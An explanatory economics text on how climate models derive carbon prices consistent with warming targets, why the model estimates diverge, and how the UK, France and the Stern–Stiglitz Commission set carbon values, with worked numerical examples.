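Cost-benefit IAMs such as DICE describe abatement with a single equation and solve for the best level of warming. Process-based IAMs contain far more detail, including fuel trade, land use and individual technologies such as coal plants and electric cars. Modellers set a temperature limit or carbon budget in these models and use them to find a way to stay within it, along with the carbon price this would require.

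That price usually does not reflect climate damage. According to *Mitigation pathways compatible with long-term goals*, a chapter of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, all but one of the studies behind the global scenarios in the report's database left out the effect of warming on the economy.

### One run of a model

*Policy implications of net-zero emissions* (Bistline, Binsted and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models of how the United States could reach net-zero CO2 emissions by 2050. Each modeling team began with a reference run, a projection without new climate policy. Most teams used official US energy projections for population, economic growth and travel.

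The teams then capped emissions, usually along a straight line from the present level to net zero, and did not let firms save or borrow permits between years. In a global run, modellers more often set a carbon budget for the whole period, and the model then calculates the timing of the cuts as well. Modellers also have to supply the cost and performance of every technology. The 14 teams did not use a common set of technology costs or fuel prices.

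The last step is to solve the model. Some models find the cheapest mix of technologies that meets demand within the cap. Others simulate consumers choosing between technologies, or balance supply and demand across the whole economy. In most of the 14 models, the resulting carbon price is the shadow price of the cap.

A much smaller model shows where the carbon price comes from. Suppose a country needs 100 million megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity a year. Per MWh, coal power costs $50 and emits 1 tonne of CO2, gas costs $65 and emits 0.4 tonnes, and clean power costs $95 and emits nothing. Without a cap on emissions, coal supplies all the electricity for $5 billion and emits 100 million tonnes.

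Replacing coal with gas costs $15 per MWh and cuts emissions by 0.6 tonnes, or $25 a tonne. Replacing gas with clean power costs $30 per MWh and cuts emissions by 0.4 tonnes, or $75 a tonne. Under a cap of 70 million tonnes, the cheapest mix is half coal and half gas, and the carbon price is $25. Under a cap of 20 million tonnes, it is half gas and half clean power, and the carbon price is $75. The stricter cap raises the total cost to $8 billion, and the increase over the cost with no cap averages $37.50 for each tonne cut. The carbon price is twice that average because it is the cost of cutting only the last tonne.

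### The range of prices

The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 degrees gave 2030 carbon prices of $135–6,050 a tonne for limiting warming to 1.5 degrees and $15–220 for 2 degrees, in 2010 dollars (cited in Kaufman, Barron and colleagues, *Net Zero Carbon Prices*, 2020). The two ranges overlap, so a price of $150 in 2030 could be consistent with either limit, depending on the model.

The Sixth Assessment chapter confirms that stricter limits require higher carbon prices in every type of model. The price difference between stricter and looser limits is larger in the near term than later in the century, since a small carbon budget leaves little time to wait for cheaper technology. The marginal abatement cost also rises increasingly steeply as emissions fall, and estimates of it vary more between models.

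Models differ less in their estimates of total cost than in their carbon prices. In the Sixth Assessment scenarios, the median run for 1.5 degrees lowers the annual growth of consumption over the century by 0.04 percentage points, with an interquartile range (the middle half of the runs) of 0.02 to 0.06. For 2 degrees, the median is 0.03 points and the range is 0.01 to 0.05. After 80 years, consumption at these medians is about 3 per cent lower than it would have been for 1.5 degrees and 2.4 per cent lower for 2 degrees, before counting any benefit from less warming. The total cost can be modest even when the carbon price is very high, if that price applies only to the last few tonnes.

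*emIAM v1.0* (2022), which fitted marginal abatement cost (MAC) curves to the results of nine global IAMs, shows the spread between models even more clearly. The carbon price never passes $500 a tonne in AIM and COFFEE, but it can exceed $5,000 in POLES and MESSAGE.

More recent results for the United States vary almost as much. Bistline and colleagues calculated that each dollar on the carbon price lowered US emissions in 2050 by 0.06 to 0.31 per cent in all but one model. Since net zero is a cut of 100 per cent, this implies prices of very roughly $320 to $1,700 a tonne in 2023 dollars. The global models in the Sixth Assessment database generally produce a larger cut for each dollar. The US models contain more technical detail, but Bistline and colleagues warn against reading the models' prices as forecasts.

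Researchers disagree about whether these ranges are narrower than those for the SCC. Evans, Knoedler-Thoma and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon values literature review*, a report for the UK government, concluded that they generally are. Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021), in *Keep climate policy focused on the social cost of carbon*, replied to a similar argument that IAM prices for a two-degree limit varied more than the US government's own SCC estimates. But the US government had used only three models and three discount rates, so its estimates covered only part of the disagreement about damage. Evans and colleagues' conclusion is more plausible for published estimates as a whole, at least for 2 degrees. For 1.5 degrees, the highest price in the 2018 range is about 45 times the lowest, so there is little reason to consider a target-consistent price more precise than the SCC.

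### Why the models disagree

Models differ in how far ahead their simulated investors can see. In a model with perfect foresight, nobody builds a coal plant in 2027 that a cap will close in 2040. A recursive-dynamic model solves one period at a time, so investors may build the plant because it is profitable today, and a higher carbon price is then needed to close it early. *emIAM* found more scattered results in IMAGE and POLES, and suggested that this may be because both are recursive-dynamic. Neither assumption is realistic. Real investors look ahead, but the IPCC points out that they may not act early if they suspect governments will abandon the policy.

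In models that optimise over time, the discount rate changes the price path, as it did in the worked example with a fixed budget. The hurdle rate, which is the return investors require, has a separate effect because clean power needs a lot of capital at the start. Evans and colleagues cite a study by Fabian Kesicki in which hurdle rates, the range of available abatement options and demand had the largest effects on abatement costs.

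The formula for the cost of electricity in Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, shows why. The cost per unit is

(I × C + O)/Y,

where I is the investment per kilowatt of capacity, C is the share of it that investors recover each year, O is the annual running cost and Y is the annual output. A solar plant that costs $1,000 per kilowatt to build and $10 a year to run, and produces 1,500 kilowatt-hours a year, generates electricity at $53 per MWh if C is 7 per cent and $100 if C is 14 per cent. Across countries, C ranges from about 5 to 20 per cent. Two modellers who agree on the price of solar panels can therefore still disagree about the price of solar power.

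Carbon removal can have an even larger effect. If machines can take unlimited CO2 out of the air at $300 a tonne, the carbon price doesn't rise above $300, even if stopping the last aircraft emissions would cost $1,000 a tonne. In the models that Bistline and colleagues compared, direct air capture was assumed to cost $250–500 a tonne. When the modellers restricted carbon capture and storage, which traps CO2 and stores it underground, many models could no longer reach net zero by 2050. In those that could, the marginal cost was 2 to 10 times as high. A low carbon price for 2050 may therefore reflect little more than the modeller's optimism about a technology that hardly exists at scale.

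Lower energy demand reduces the carbon price because there are fewer emissions to abate. The IPCC cites a study of the recovery from Covid-19 in which a scenario with low energy demand lowered the carbon price for limiting warming to 1.5 degrees by 19 per cent. Demand can also be higher than modellers expect. The US comparison does not include changes since 2022 in projected electricity use by data centres.

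Most global runs also assume that every country faces the same carbon price. If countries divided the effort fairly but could not trade permits, prices could differ between regions by a factor of up to 100, according to a study by Nico Bauer and colleagues that the IPCC cites. Large payments between countries would avoid these differences, but few governments have shown willingness to make them.

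### When regulation does part of the work

A model's carbon price equals the cost of cutting the last tonne only if the price is the only policy reducing emissions. Most governments also use subsidies, efficiency standards and bans. The next table uses the small electricity model from earlier, with a cap of 20 million tonnes and an added rule requiring a minimum share of clean power.

| Policy | Coal | Gas | Clean | Carbon price needed | Total cost |
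|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price alone | 0% | 50% | 50% | $75 | $8.0 billion |
| Price and at least 50% clean power | 0% | 50% | 50% | $25 | $8.0 billion |
| Price and at least 60% clean power | 7% | 33% | 60% | $25 | $8.2 billion |
| At least 80% clean power | 20% | 0% | 80% | $0 | $8.6 billion |

In the second row, the rule brings in the clean power, so the carbon price only has to be high enough to replace coal with gas. The country's electricity mix and total cost are the same as with a price alone, but the carbon price is a third as high. In the last row, the country needs no carbon price, even though it meets the cap in the most expensive way. A low carbon price in a model with many regulations is therefore not evidence that the target is cheap to meet.

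In the second row, a $25 tax is enough alongside the clean power rule, but $25 is too low a carbon value for appraising other policies. A government that used it would reject a home insulation scheme that saves CO2 at $50 a tonne, while its clean power rule cuts CO2 at $75 a tonne by replacing gas. It needs to use $75 for appraisal, because that is the cost per tonne it could avoid if the insulation scheme let it relax the rule.

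Among the 14 US models, one called EPS reaches net zero through standards and subsidies instead of a carbon price. A comparison of carbon prices that included it would reflect the choice of policy as much as the cost of abatement. Regulation can still be worthwhile where a carbon price works badly, for instance where landlords choose the heating system but tenants pay the bills. A standard may then lower both the total cost and the carbon price. The small model rules this out because it assumes that everyone always picks the cheapest option.

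### Projected and actual technology costs

Process-based models have a poor record on the cost of some clean technologies. Evans and colleagues report that the costs of renewable electricity and electric vehicles fell far faster than modellers had projected. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that solar power has become about 100 times cheaper since the 1980s, and onshore wind about 10 times cheaper. They argue that forecasters could have predicted much of this by extrapolating past trends, as a few did.

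Solar module costs have fallen by about 12 per cent a year since 1990. A modeller who assumed a fall of 5 per cent a year would have projected a cost after ten years that was more than twice the actual one. The error in the carbon price can be even larger, because the price depends on the gap between the costs of clean and dirty power. In the small electricity model, cutting the cost of clean power by 11 per cent, from $95 to $85, lowers the carbon price by a third, from $75 to $50.

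Different technologies need different corrections, however. Wind turbines have become cheaper by only about 4 per cent a year, and the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind power to cost about $43 per MWh in 2050 and never to fall below about $35. They expect solar to reach $8, or $12–15 if its cost depends on how much the world installs and installation slows as the market matures. These figures exclude the cost of storing electricity for when there is no sun or wind.

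Cheap solar power also lowers the total cost of a strict target more reliably than it lowers the carbon price. Once a country has cleaned up its power stations, the last tonnes of emissions come from sources like aircraft and steelworks, and the carbon price depends on the cost of cutting or offsetting them. Past errors on solar are therefore good evidence that older models overestimated the cost of cutting emissions from electricity, but weaker evidence that their carbon prices for net zero were too high.

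### Models that find no solution

Average carbon prices across models are biased downward when the limit is strict. If a model has no feasible way to meet the limit, it produces no carbon price and drops out of the average. The models that drop out tend to be those in which abatement is most difficult, so the average comes from models with more optimistic assumptions about abatement.

Suppose five models give prices of $50, $100, $150, $200 and $300 for a limit of 2 degrees, with a median of $150. A limit of 1.5 degrees doubles the price in the first three models, and the other two have no solution. The median of the remaining prices ($100, $200 and $300) is $200, only a third higher than before, even though the price doubled in every model that had a solution.

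The IPCC acknowledges this statistical bias, which Massimo Tavoni and Richard Tol pointed out in 2010. It describes a comparison in which every model could meet a limit of 1.5 degrees in a world with favourable social and economic trends, but none could in a more difficult one, so any average price for 1.5 degrees from that comparison leaves out the difficult world. Modellers have sometimes also agreed not to report runs with carbon prices above a chosen level, which also excludes high-cost results. The finding that marginal costs are 2 to 10 times as high without carbon capture likewise comes only from the models that still reached net zero.

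*The fiscal implications of stringent climate policy* (2023), a study of carbon tax revenue in the Sixth Assessment database, gives every model equal weight as a starting point, so that a model with hundreds of runs does not outweigh one with five. The study does not correct for missing runs. Comparing prices only within models that solved for both limits would partly fix this, and would have shown the doubling in the example. Reporting the number of models that failed beside the median would also partly help. A failed run is evidence that a target is hard to meet, but it does not prove the target is impossible, since the model may lack a technology or a change in behaviour that could help.

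### Pricing only the next decade

Many of these disagreements concern technology several decades away. Kaufman and colleagues therefore proposed the "near-term to net zero" method, in which a government sets carbon prices for only about the next ten years. The government first chooses a date for net-zero emissions and then a path to that date. It uses a model to find the carbon price that, together with its other policies, would keep emissions on the path in the near term. It repeats the modelling regularly as technology and policy change.

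They tried the method on the United States with GCAM-USA, a model in which firms and households respond only to current market conditions, so assumptions about technology in 2050 do not affect the price in 2025. They set a straight-line path from current emissions to net zero and assumed that the government also supported new technology, limited air pollution and promoted energy efficiency. The table gives their main results in 2018 dollars.

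| Date of net zero | Carbon price in 2025 | Approximate price in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2060 | $32 | $64 |
| 2050 | $52 | $104 |
| 2040 | $93 | $186 |

Under other assumptions about inputs such as oil prices and accompanying policies, the price for net zero by 2050 ranged from $34 to $64 in 2025 and from $77 to $124 in 2030, according to the abstract of *A near-term to net zero alternative to the social cost of carbon*. These ranges are far narrower than the IPCC's, but they come from one model and one country. The prices are also relatively low, partly because other policies also cut emissions and partly because the United States could replace many coal plants cheaply. They would be too low as carbon values for the reason given in the electricity example.

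The narrow range also leaves out the most important choice, the net-zero date. Moving that date from 2060 to 2040 nearly triples the price in 2025, a larger change than all the tested assumptions produce for a fixed date. PNNL (2020), the US laboratory where one of the method's developers worked, describes policymakers as choosing a path that "imperfectly balances the benefits and costs" of cutting emissions. But the method contains no procedure for striking that balance, so policymakers have to make the difficult judgement about damage before the modelling starts.

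A net-zero date alone does not determine the emissions path either. Suppose a country emits 5 billion tonnes a year and has to reach net zero in 25 years. If it cuts emissions in a straight line from now, it emits 62.5 billion tonnes in total. If it waits ten years and then cuts in a straight line, it emits 87.5 billion tonnes, or 40 per cent more. The first path requires a carbon price now, ten years before the second does.

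A straight line is simple but unlikely to be the cheapest path. In the results for 2050, the carbon price doubles in five years, growing about 15 per cent a year, whereas on the cheapest path it would grow only at the discount rate. If the model's costs are right, it would be cheaper for the United States to cut emissions faster at first and more slowly later. There may be good reasons not to, such as the difficulty of building power lines quickly, but the argument for a straight line would have to include them.

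Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues object that any target-consistent price depends on a political decision. The first Trump administration had no emissions target, so this method would have given it a carbon price of zero. The group expected a record of peer review to make the SCC harder to undermine, but the second Trump administration withdrew the SCC in 2025, so the record offered less protection than they had hoped. Their objection is stronger when applied to how governments explain a change in price. A government that changes its SCC has to change a discount rate, a damage function or some other input that critics can examine. If it instead moves its net-zero date from 2050 to 2060, the price falls by more than a third, and the near-term method doesn't require the government to say how much extra damage it is willing to accept.

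## The United Kingdom's switch to target-consistent carbon values

Until 2009, the British government appraised policies with a carbon value based on estimated damage. Since then it has used values based on the cost of meeting its climate targets. It published the calculations behind the change, along with outside economists' reviews and its replies to them.

### The 2007 shadow price

In December 2007 the government set a carbon value of £25.50 for a tonne emitted that year, rising by 2 per cent a year above inflation. It called this the Shadow Price of Carbon, but the figure was a social cost of carbon (SCC) from the modelling for the Stern Review, not the shadow price of any limit.

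Stern's team had found that the SCC depends on how far the rest of the world limits emissions. If the world adopted no new climate policy, a tonne emitted in 2008 would do £73.60 of damage. If the world held greenhouse gases to the equivalent of 550 parts per million (ppm) of CO2, the same tonne would do £26, because each extra tonne does less harm in a cooler world. The Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC) noted that other modellers had not always found such a gap.

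The government chose the figure for 550 ppm, which gave the highest price in Stern's recommended range of 450–550 ppm. But even this figure assumed that the world would act strongly on climate change. In *Peer Review of Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal*, Paul Ekins objected that this assumption was self-defeating, because a low carbon value makes high-carbon projects look worthwhile. If many countries build such projects, the world will not reach the low concentrations that justified the value. He gave the example of a third runway at Heathrow, which he thought looked economically viable in the appraisal only because the carbon price was low.

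### Why the government replaced it

DECC dropped the shadow price in July 2009 mainly because nobody could estimate damage reliably. Published estimates ran from zero to more than £1,000 per tonne of carbon (about £270 per tonne of CO2). The department thought that warming above 2 degrees might bring catastrophic losses that were very hard to value.

Ekins went further and called the old method theoretically unsound, arguing that the SCC's measure of harm from one more tonne means little if a small increase in emissions could trigger a sudden jump in damage at an unknown point. That criticism is too strong, because an analyst can still calculate the expected harm by multiplying the size of the jump by the chance that the tonne causes it. But the evidence about that chance is poor.

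The department also thought that using the SCC was circular, because an analyst has to assume a path for greenhouse gas concentrations to calculate the SCC, but needs the SCC to choose the best path. Models such as DICE avoid this by solving for both at once, so the problem is practical rather than logical.

A more immediate reason was the Climate Change Act 2008. It required the UK to cut emissions by 80 per cent between 1990 and 2050 and created statutory carbon budgets, the first three of which covered 2008 to 2022. The shadow price was not linked to these caps, so departments would reject measures needed to meet them if the price was too low, and approve measures that cost more than necessary if it was too high.

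The 80 per cent target came from the Committee on Climate Change, the government's statutory adviser, which based it on two conditions. The central estimate of warming in 2100 should stay close to 2 degrees, and the chance of 4 degrees should stay below 1 per cent. The committee calculated that global emissions would have to fall to 20–24 billion tonnes a year by 2050, then worked out the UK's share. Ekins questioned the second condition because a chart in the department's draft suggested an 8 per cent chance of exceeding 4 degrees at 450 ppm. The two figures may refer to different dates, since the planet keeps warming long after concentrations stabilise.

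DECC's last argument was that carbon values tied to agreed targets would leave countries less room to free-ride. Every country benefits when others cut emissions, so each has an incentive to leave the work to them. If each country calculated its own SCC, it could choose a low estimate and do little. The argument holds once countries have agreed on demanding targets, but a country can also free-ride by negotiating a weak target.

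### Capped and uncapped tonnes

The new method had two prices for the same gas. The EU Emissions Trading System capped total emissions across the EU from the sectors it covered, mainly power stations and heavy industry, which produced about half of emissions. If a British policy cut a power station's emissions by a tonne, it freed a permit that let someone elsewhere in the EU emit that tonne, so total emissions stayed the same and Britain gained only the price of the permit. DECC put this "traded" price at £25 a tonne for 2020, in 2009 prices.

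Emissions from cars, gas boilers and farms fell outside the system, but the UK had a separate target for them. Cutting a tonne from these sources saved the UK the marginal abatement cost (MAC) of cutting another tonne to meet that target. DECC set this "non-traded" price at £60 a tonne for 2020.

Suppose insulating a house costs £40 for each tonne of emissions it saves. If the house has a gas boiler, the insulation passes the test, because the country would otherwise pay £60 to save a tonne elsewhere. If the house has electric heating, the insulation fails, because a permit costs only £25. With an average price of £42.50, the insulation would pass in both houses, wasting £15 a tonne on the electrically heated one. A measure costing £50 a tonne in gas-heated homes would fail, even though the country needs measures costing up to £60 a tonne to meet its target.

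The economist Andrew Sentance opposed the two prices because he thought they would build market imperfections into government decisions. Johnson (2009), in *Review of DECC draft*, accepted their logic but thought they showed that the policy lacked coherence. Britain could have cut emissions more cheaply by doing more in the traded sector and less outside it, as in the earlier example of a country with caps on two separate sectors. DECC replied in *Response of Government Economists to Peer Reviewers Comments* that it was not endorsing the split by using two prices in appraisal. Given two separate targets, using two prices was right because an average price would have raised the cost of meeting them.

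DECC assumed that the two prices would converge at £70 by 2030 and rise to £200 in 2050. Watkiss (2009), in *Peer Review of the Proposed Revised Approach to Carbon Valuation*, was alarmed that the traded price would rise from about £25 to £70 in ten years, or 11 per cent a year, much faster than the Hotelling rule implies. Watkiss feared that Britain would build high-carbon plants in the meantime and make later targets very expensive or even impossible to meet.

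DECC answered that if the early caps were too loose, the government should tighten them and leave the appraisal values alone. The price path also offers some protection against the danger Watkiss described. If a power station will run until 2045, appraisers value its emissions in that year at £168 a tonne, not £25.

### How DECC calculated the prices

DECC estimated the traded price with its own model of the permit market. The central estimate was £25, with a range of £14–31 for low and high fuel prices. Five outside forecasts were above £25, at £27–37, but the department preferred a model whose assumptions it could see and change.

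For the non-traded price, the department started from a projection of 352.9 million tonnes of emissions in 2020. The target allowed 310.4 million, so the country had to cut 42.5 million tonnes. The department then read the cost of cutting the last tonne from a marginal abatement cost (MAC) curve built by the Committee on Climate Change. The resulting price depended heavily on which cuts the curve included.

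| Cuts included in the MAC curve | Price for 2020 |
|---|---|
| Everything the committee considered feasible | £49 |
| The same, without changes in driving habits | £63 |
| Cautious government estimate for transport | £92 |
| Stricter standard for new cars | £63 |
| Stricter car standard, plus measures to stop people driving more | £33 |
| Stricter car standard, but no cuts in gases other than CO2 | £111 |

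The fifth row allows for the rebound effect, in which people drive efficient cars further because they are cheaper to run. This cancels some of the savings unless the government prevents it. DECC rounded its main results to £60, plus or minus 50 per cent, a range that excludes the £111.

Johnson had warned about this sensitivity. On his reading of the draft, overestimating the feasible cuts by perhaps 10 per cent could nearly double the price, while slightly easier cuts could push it towards zero. The Oxford economist Dieter Helm, in *Peer Review*, complained that the draft gave a "spurious impression of certainty" and didn't compare past cost forecasts with actual costs. DECC responded by testing more scenarios, which show how much the price depends on the assumptions analysts think to vary. Its reply does not include the comparison Helm wanted, which would also have shown the effect of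 things analysts had failed to foresee.

The department adjusted the curve for air pollution. Heating homes with wood and other biomass cost £56 per tonne of CO2 saved, but in homes off the gas grid the smoke did another £53 of harm, raising the total to £109. Watkiss thought it inconsistent to combine a damage estimate for smoke with an abatement cost for carbon. This can reasonably be defended, though, because smoke does its harm soon and nearby, where researchers can measure it, while most of the harm from CO2 lies far in the future.

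The prices for 2030 and 2050 came mainly from GLOCAF, a government model of global abatement costs. DECC averaged the model's results for limits of 475 and 500 ppm, which gave about £65 in 2030 and £255 in 2050. After comparing these figures with other models, it settled on £70 and £200, each with a range of 50 per cent either way.

For both figures, DECC assumed that a worldwide carbon market would exist by 2030, and it acknowledged that this assumption gave the lowest possible cost. In one set of runs for 475 ppm, the price in 2030 was £78 with free trade between regions and averaged £312 without it. If governments fail to create such a market, an appraisal value based on one understates the cost of meeting the target.

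### The remaining role of the SCC

DECC kept the SCC only to help set targets, since a price derived from a target cannot be used to test that target. If the SCC and the target-consistent price were far apart, the department thought the government should reconsider the target rather than simply change the carbon value.

The comparison depends heavily on which SCC is used. DECC compared its £200 carbon value for 2050 with Stern's estimate of about £180 for a world without climate policy, and found them broadly in line. But DECC's own table also gave a damage cost of £62 for 2050 on the 550 ppm path. The £180 figure helps show whether acting is better than doing nothing, but the £62 figure is more relevant to whether the last tonne cut is worth its cost, because by then the world would already have cut emissions deeply.

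The department argued that neither figure should cap the carbon value, because both left out too much. Stern had suggested that his review might understate damage by as much as 50 per cent, and giving more weight to poor people's losses would add about a third. Even if the true damage were twice the estimate, the two corrections together would raise £62 only to about £165. The £200 therefore also relied on a judgement about catastrophic risks that the estimates did not capture.

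In its appraisal of the Climate Change Act, the government assumed that the world would do nothing if the UK did nothing. It valued UK emissions without the Act at the high SCC and the remaining emissions under the Act at the low one. If emissions fell from 100 million tonnes to 20 million, and the two SCCs were £73.60 and £26 a tonne, this method would give a benefit of £6.8 billion, whereas valuing the 80 million tonnes saved at £26 would give £2.1 billion. DECC defended the assumption by arguing that a strong global agreement was unlikely without countries like the UK. Even so, the method counts a change in the whole world's behaviour as a benefit of one country's law, and the UK is unlikely to have nearly that much influence.

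### Helm's and Hamilton's objections

According to DECC's reply, most reviewers strongly supported the switch and none opposed it. Helm's support was conditional. He held that a target-consistent price shows which policies meet a target at least cost, while the SCC is relevant to whether the target is a good one. A government needs to know both. He added that if the SCC turned out to be much lower than the abatement cost, the target would look badly set, and businesses would have less reason to believe the government would keep to it.

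Kirk Hamilton, who worked at the World Bank but was giving his personal opinion, made a more basic objection in *Comments on Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal*. He argued that an appraisal without the SCC is not really an economic analysis but something closer to a financial one, because it counts what emissions cost the country in permits or in meeting its targets, not what they cost the world. Johnson similarly doubted whether the cost of the most expensive measure needed to meet a target is "an economic value in the usual sense".

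Hamilton also saw an ethical risk that, if the government's own SCC estimate exceeded the price it used, it could knowingly approve projects that harmed the global climate. The traded price of £25 for 2020 was below the old damage-based value of £34. But as long as the EU cap held, an extra tonne from a British power station meant a tonne less elsewhere, so global emissions would not rise. For uncapped emissions, the new value of £60 was above £34, although a damage estimate above £60 would bring back the problem. DECC's reply quotes the other reviewers but does not mention Hamilton or answer his ethical point.

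He describes the method accurately, but that does not make the method wrong. As long as the country meets its target, the real cost of a project's emissions is the cost of an offsetting cut elsewhere. If the country misses the target, the project's emissions cause climate damage that the appraisal does not measure.

### The 2021 revision

By 2021 the UK had joined the Paris Agreement, replaced its 80 per cent target with net zero by 2050 and left the EU emissions trading system. The cost of renewable power and batteries had also fallen faster than expected. BEIS, the department then responsible, revised the carbon values that September.

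Its calculation began with models in the IPCC's database that limit warming to 1.5 degrees, with at most a small temporary overshoot. Their median carbon price for 2040 was £326, in 2020 prices. BEIS used this as an anchor and assumed that the value grows by 1.5 per cent a year, so the carbon value for any year t is

£326 × 1.015^(t − 2040).

This gives £260 for 2025, £280 for 2030 and £378 for 2050, with a range of plus or minus 50 per cent. In 2022 prices, the 2025 value is £273, which is the figure appraisals use now.

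BEIS chose 2040 because models for 2050 rely on technologies whose costs nobody knows, while a nearer date might miss the expensive cuts needed later. The government's own model, an updated GLOCAF, gave £576 for 2040, which was 77 per cent higher than the anchor and above the £489 top of the official range. BEIS preferred the IPCC figure because it drew on many peer-reviewed models and was independent of the government. These are good reasons for centring the range on the IPCC figure, but they do not explain why the range should exclude the government's own result. The IPCC median may also be too low, because it leaves out models that could not meet the limit.

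The growth rate was just as important. The IPCC median doubled from £163 in 2030 to £326 in 2040, or about 7.2 per cent growth a year. BEIS used a much slower rate, so its value for 2030 is £280, far above the IPCC median for that year. The table shows how the value for 2025 depends on both choices. The 3.5 per cent in the second row is the discount rate Johnson would have used in 2009.

| Value in 2040 | Growth a year | Value in 2025 |
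|---|---|---|
| £326 | 1.5% | £260 |
| £326 | 3.5% | £195 |
| £326 | 7.2% | £115 |
| £576 | 1.5% | £461 |

BEIS justified the slow growth by noting that UK targets require a larger share of the cuts to happen early than the global scenarios do. It also expected early investment to make clean technology cheaper. Both arguments support a higher value in the 2020s, but neither implies a growth rate of exactly 1.5 per cent, which BEIS called indicative. The values are therefore only loosely tied to the cost of meeting UK targets, because the anchor is a global cost and the path to it is a judgement about how the UK differs from the world.

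The revision also stopped valuing capped and uncapped tonnes differently. The UK now had its own trading scheme, and BEIS argued that the sectors in it would probably need further measures to reach net zero, so a tonne saved there should count as much as any other. This argument is weaker than DECC's earlier case for separate prices, because when a policy saves a tonne under a fixed cap, another firm can still use the permit. The saved tonne is worth the full carbon value only if the government responds by tightening the cap.

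### One appraisal under three sets of values

DECC audited the use of the old shadow price in 2008–09. Of about 150 final appraisals, 16 put a figure on emissions. One covered EU rules on fluorinated gases, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The environment department expected the rules to save the equivalent of 2 million tonnes of CO2 a year and valued the total saving at £1.04 billion. The table shows the value of the saving in 2020 alone under each set of carbon values. The first two rows are in 2009 prices and the third is in 2020 prices.

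| Carbon value | Per tonne | 2 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 shadow price | £34 | £69 million |
| 2009 non-traded price | £60 | £120 million |
| 2021 value | £241 | £482 million |

If all the savings came before 2025, the 2009 switch alone would have raised the appraisal's £1.04 billion to roughly £1.8–1.9 billion. It would not have changed the decision, because more than 98 per cent of the savings already cost less than the old shadow price. The choice of carbon value matters more for measures close to the cut-off. Biomass heating, at £109 a tonne, fails in 2020 under the first two values but easily passes under the third, even after adjusting for inflation.

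Officials also have to apply the values correctly. The audit found that an appraisal of offshore electricity cables had kept the shadow price at its 2007 level for every year, which understated the carbon benefit by about £110 million. Watkiss recalled that when the government earlier used a range of values, some analysts picked the low figure, some the middle and some the high. The present range of 50 per cent either way could lead to the same inconsistency.

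### France's value

France took a similar approach in 2009, when a commission chaired by the economist Alain Quinet recommended a target-consistent value, mainly for appraising transport projects. The value started from an existing figure of €32 a tonne for 2010 and rose by 5.8 per cent a year to €100 in 2030. It then grew at roughly the public discount rate of 4 per cent, to €200 (range €150–350) in 2050.

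France's key figure of €100 was a compromise between economists and representatives of business, social and environmental groups, who had seen the results of three models. For the stricter of two climate goals, those models gave prices in 2030 from about £30 to £114 a tonne. The British department reached its £70 without such a negotiation, but it also had to choose from a wide range. After 2030 the French path roughly followed the Hotelling rule, whereas the UK's 2021 path rises much more slowly.

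### Future reviews and the Climate Change Act

BEIS promised to review the values every five years, in line with the setting of UK statutory carbon budgets, so the next review is due in 2026. In 2009 DECC had planned to review its values in 2011 and every five years after that, but the only changes BEIS lists between that plan and the full review of 2020–21 are annual updates and guidance for years after 2050. Departments therefore kept using values designed for an 80 per cent target for some time after Parliament adopted net zero in 2019.

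A change to the Climate Change Act would have altered the 2009 values directly. DECC calculated that if the EU raised its 2020 target from a 20 per cent cut to a 30 per cent cut, the non-traded price would rise from £63 to £92, even if the UK bought foreign credits to cover some of the extra cuts. A looser target would have lowered the price.

The 2021 values would respond less directly if Parliament delayed net zero or repealed the Act. The £326 anchor would not change automatically, because it comes from a global scenario for 1.5 degrees. But the main argument for raising the values by only 1.5 per cent a year is that UK targets require early cuts. Without those targets, a government could follow the IPCC median instead, which would lower the value for 2030 from £280 to £163. It could also lower the anchor by choosing a scenario for 2 degrees. A policy that saved a million tonnes in 2030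 would then lose at least £117 million of its appraised benefit, even though each tonne would do as much damage as before.

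## The Stern–Stiglitz Commission and its price corridor

The UK and France each derived a carbon value for their own appraisals. In 2017 an international commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern estimated what emitters worldwide would have to pay for governments to meet the temperature goal of the Paris Agreement. The commission gave a range of prices, often called a corridor, and the World Bank and others still compare actual carbon prices with it.

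### The Commission's task and conclusion

The Carbon Pricing Leadership Coalition, a World Bank initiative, set up the High-Level Commission on Carbon Prices (2017). The co-chairs of the coalition's assembly, Ségolène Royal and Feike Sijbesma, invited Stiglitz and Stern to lead it at the 2016 United Nations climate conference in Marrakech. Stiglitz, Stern and eleven other specialists had to identify "indicative corridors" of carbon prices that would help governments meet the Paris goal while supporting growth and development. The Commission took the goal as given and did not estimate the damage that meeting it would prevent.

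In May 2017 the commission concluded that the price should be at least $40–80 a tonne of CO2 by 2020 and at least $50–100 by 2030, provided that supportive policies were in place. The United Nations climate secretariat's notice, *A Strong Carbon Price Needed to Drive Large-Scale Climate Action* (UNFCCC, 2017), left out both "at least" and the condition about supportive policies, so a reader could easily take $100 as the most the goal would require.

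These are prices emitters pay, through a tax or for a permit, not carbon values for appraisal. The UK's carbon value for 2030, £280 a tonne, is several times higher than the middle of the Commission's range, partly because the UK started from a limit of 1.5 degrees and partly because the Commission expected regulation and public investment to deliver some of the more expensive cuts. Those measures lower the price emitters have to pay, but not the cost of cutting the last tonne.

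### Three kinds of evidence

The Commission began with technology roadmaps, which set out what each sector has to build and by when. Analysts can use these to calculate a switching price, the carbon price at which a clean technology becomes as cheap as the dirty one it replaces. In the earlier electricity model, coal power costs $50 per megawatt-hour and emits a tonne of CO2, while clean power costs $95, so the switching price is $45. If the coal plant already exists and $20 of the $50 was the cost of building it, closing it saves only $30 and the switching price rises to $65.

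The Commission cited estimates from the International Energy Agency of the switching price for new onshore wind, in dollars per tonne.

| Country | Against an existing coal plant | Against a new coal plant |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $10 | $0 |
| China | $30 | $20 |
| Germany | $80 | $60 |

Germany's figures are higher partly because it has less wind. Financing costs can matter even more. In Dominique Finon's calculations for the Commission, nuclear power competes with gas at a carbon price of €60 if investors in both require a return of 8 per cent. If a government guarantee lowers the required return on the nuclear plant to 5 per cent, €20 is enough. If investors consider the plant risky and demand 12.5 per cent, the carbon price has to be €132.

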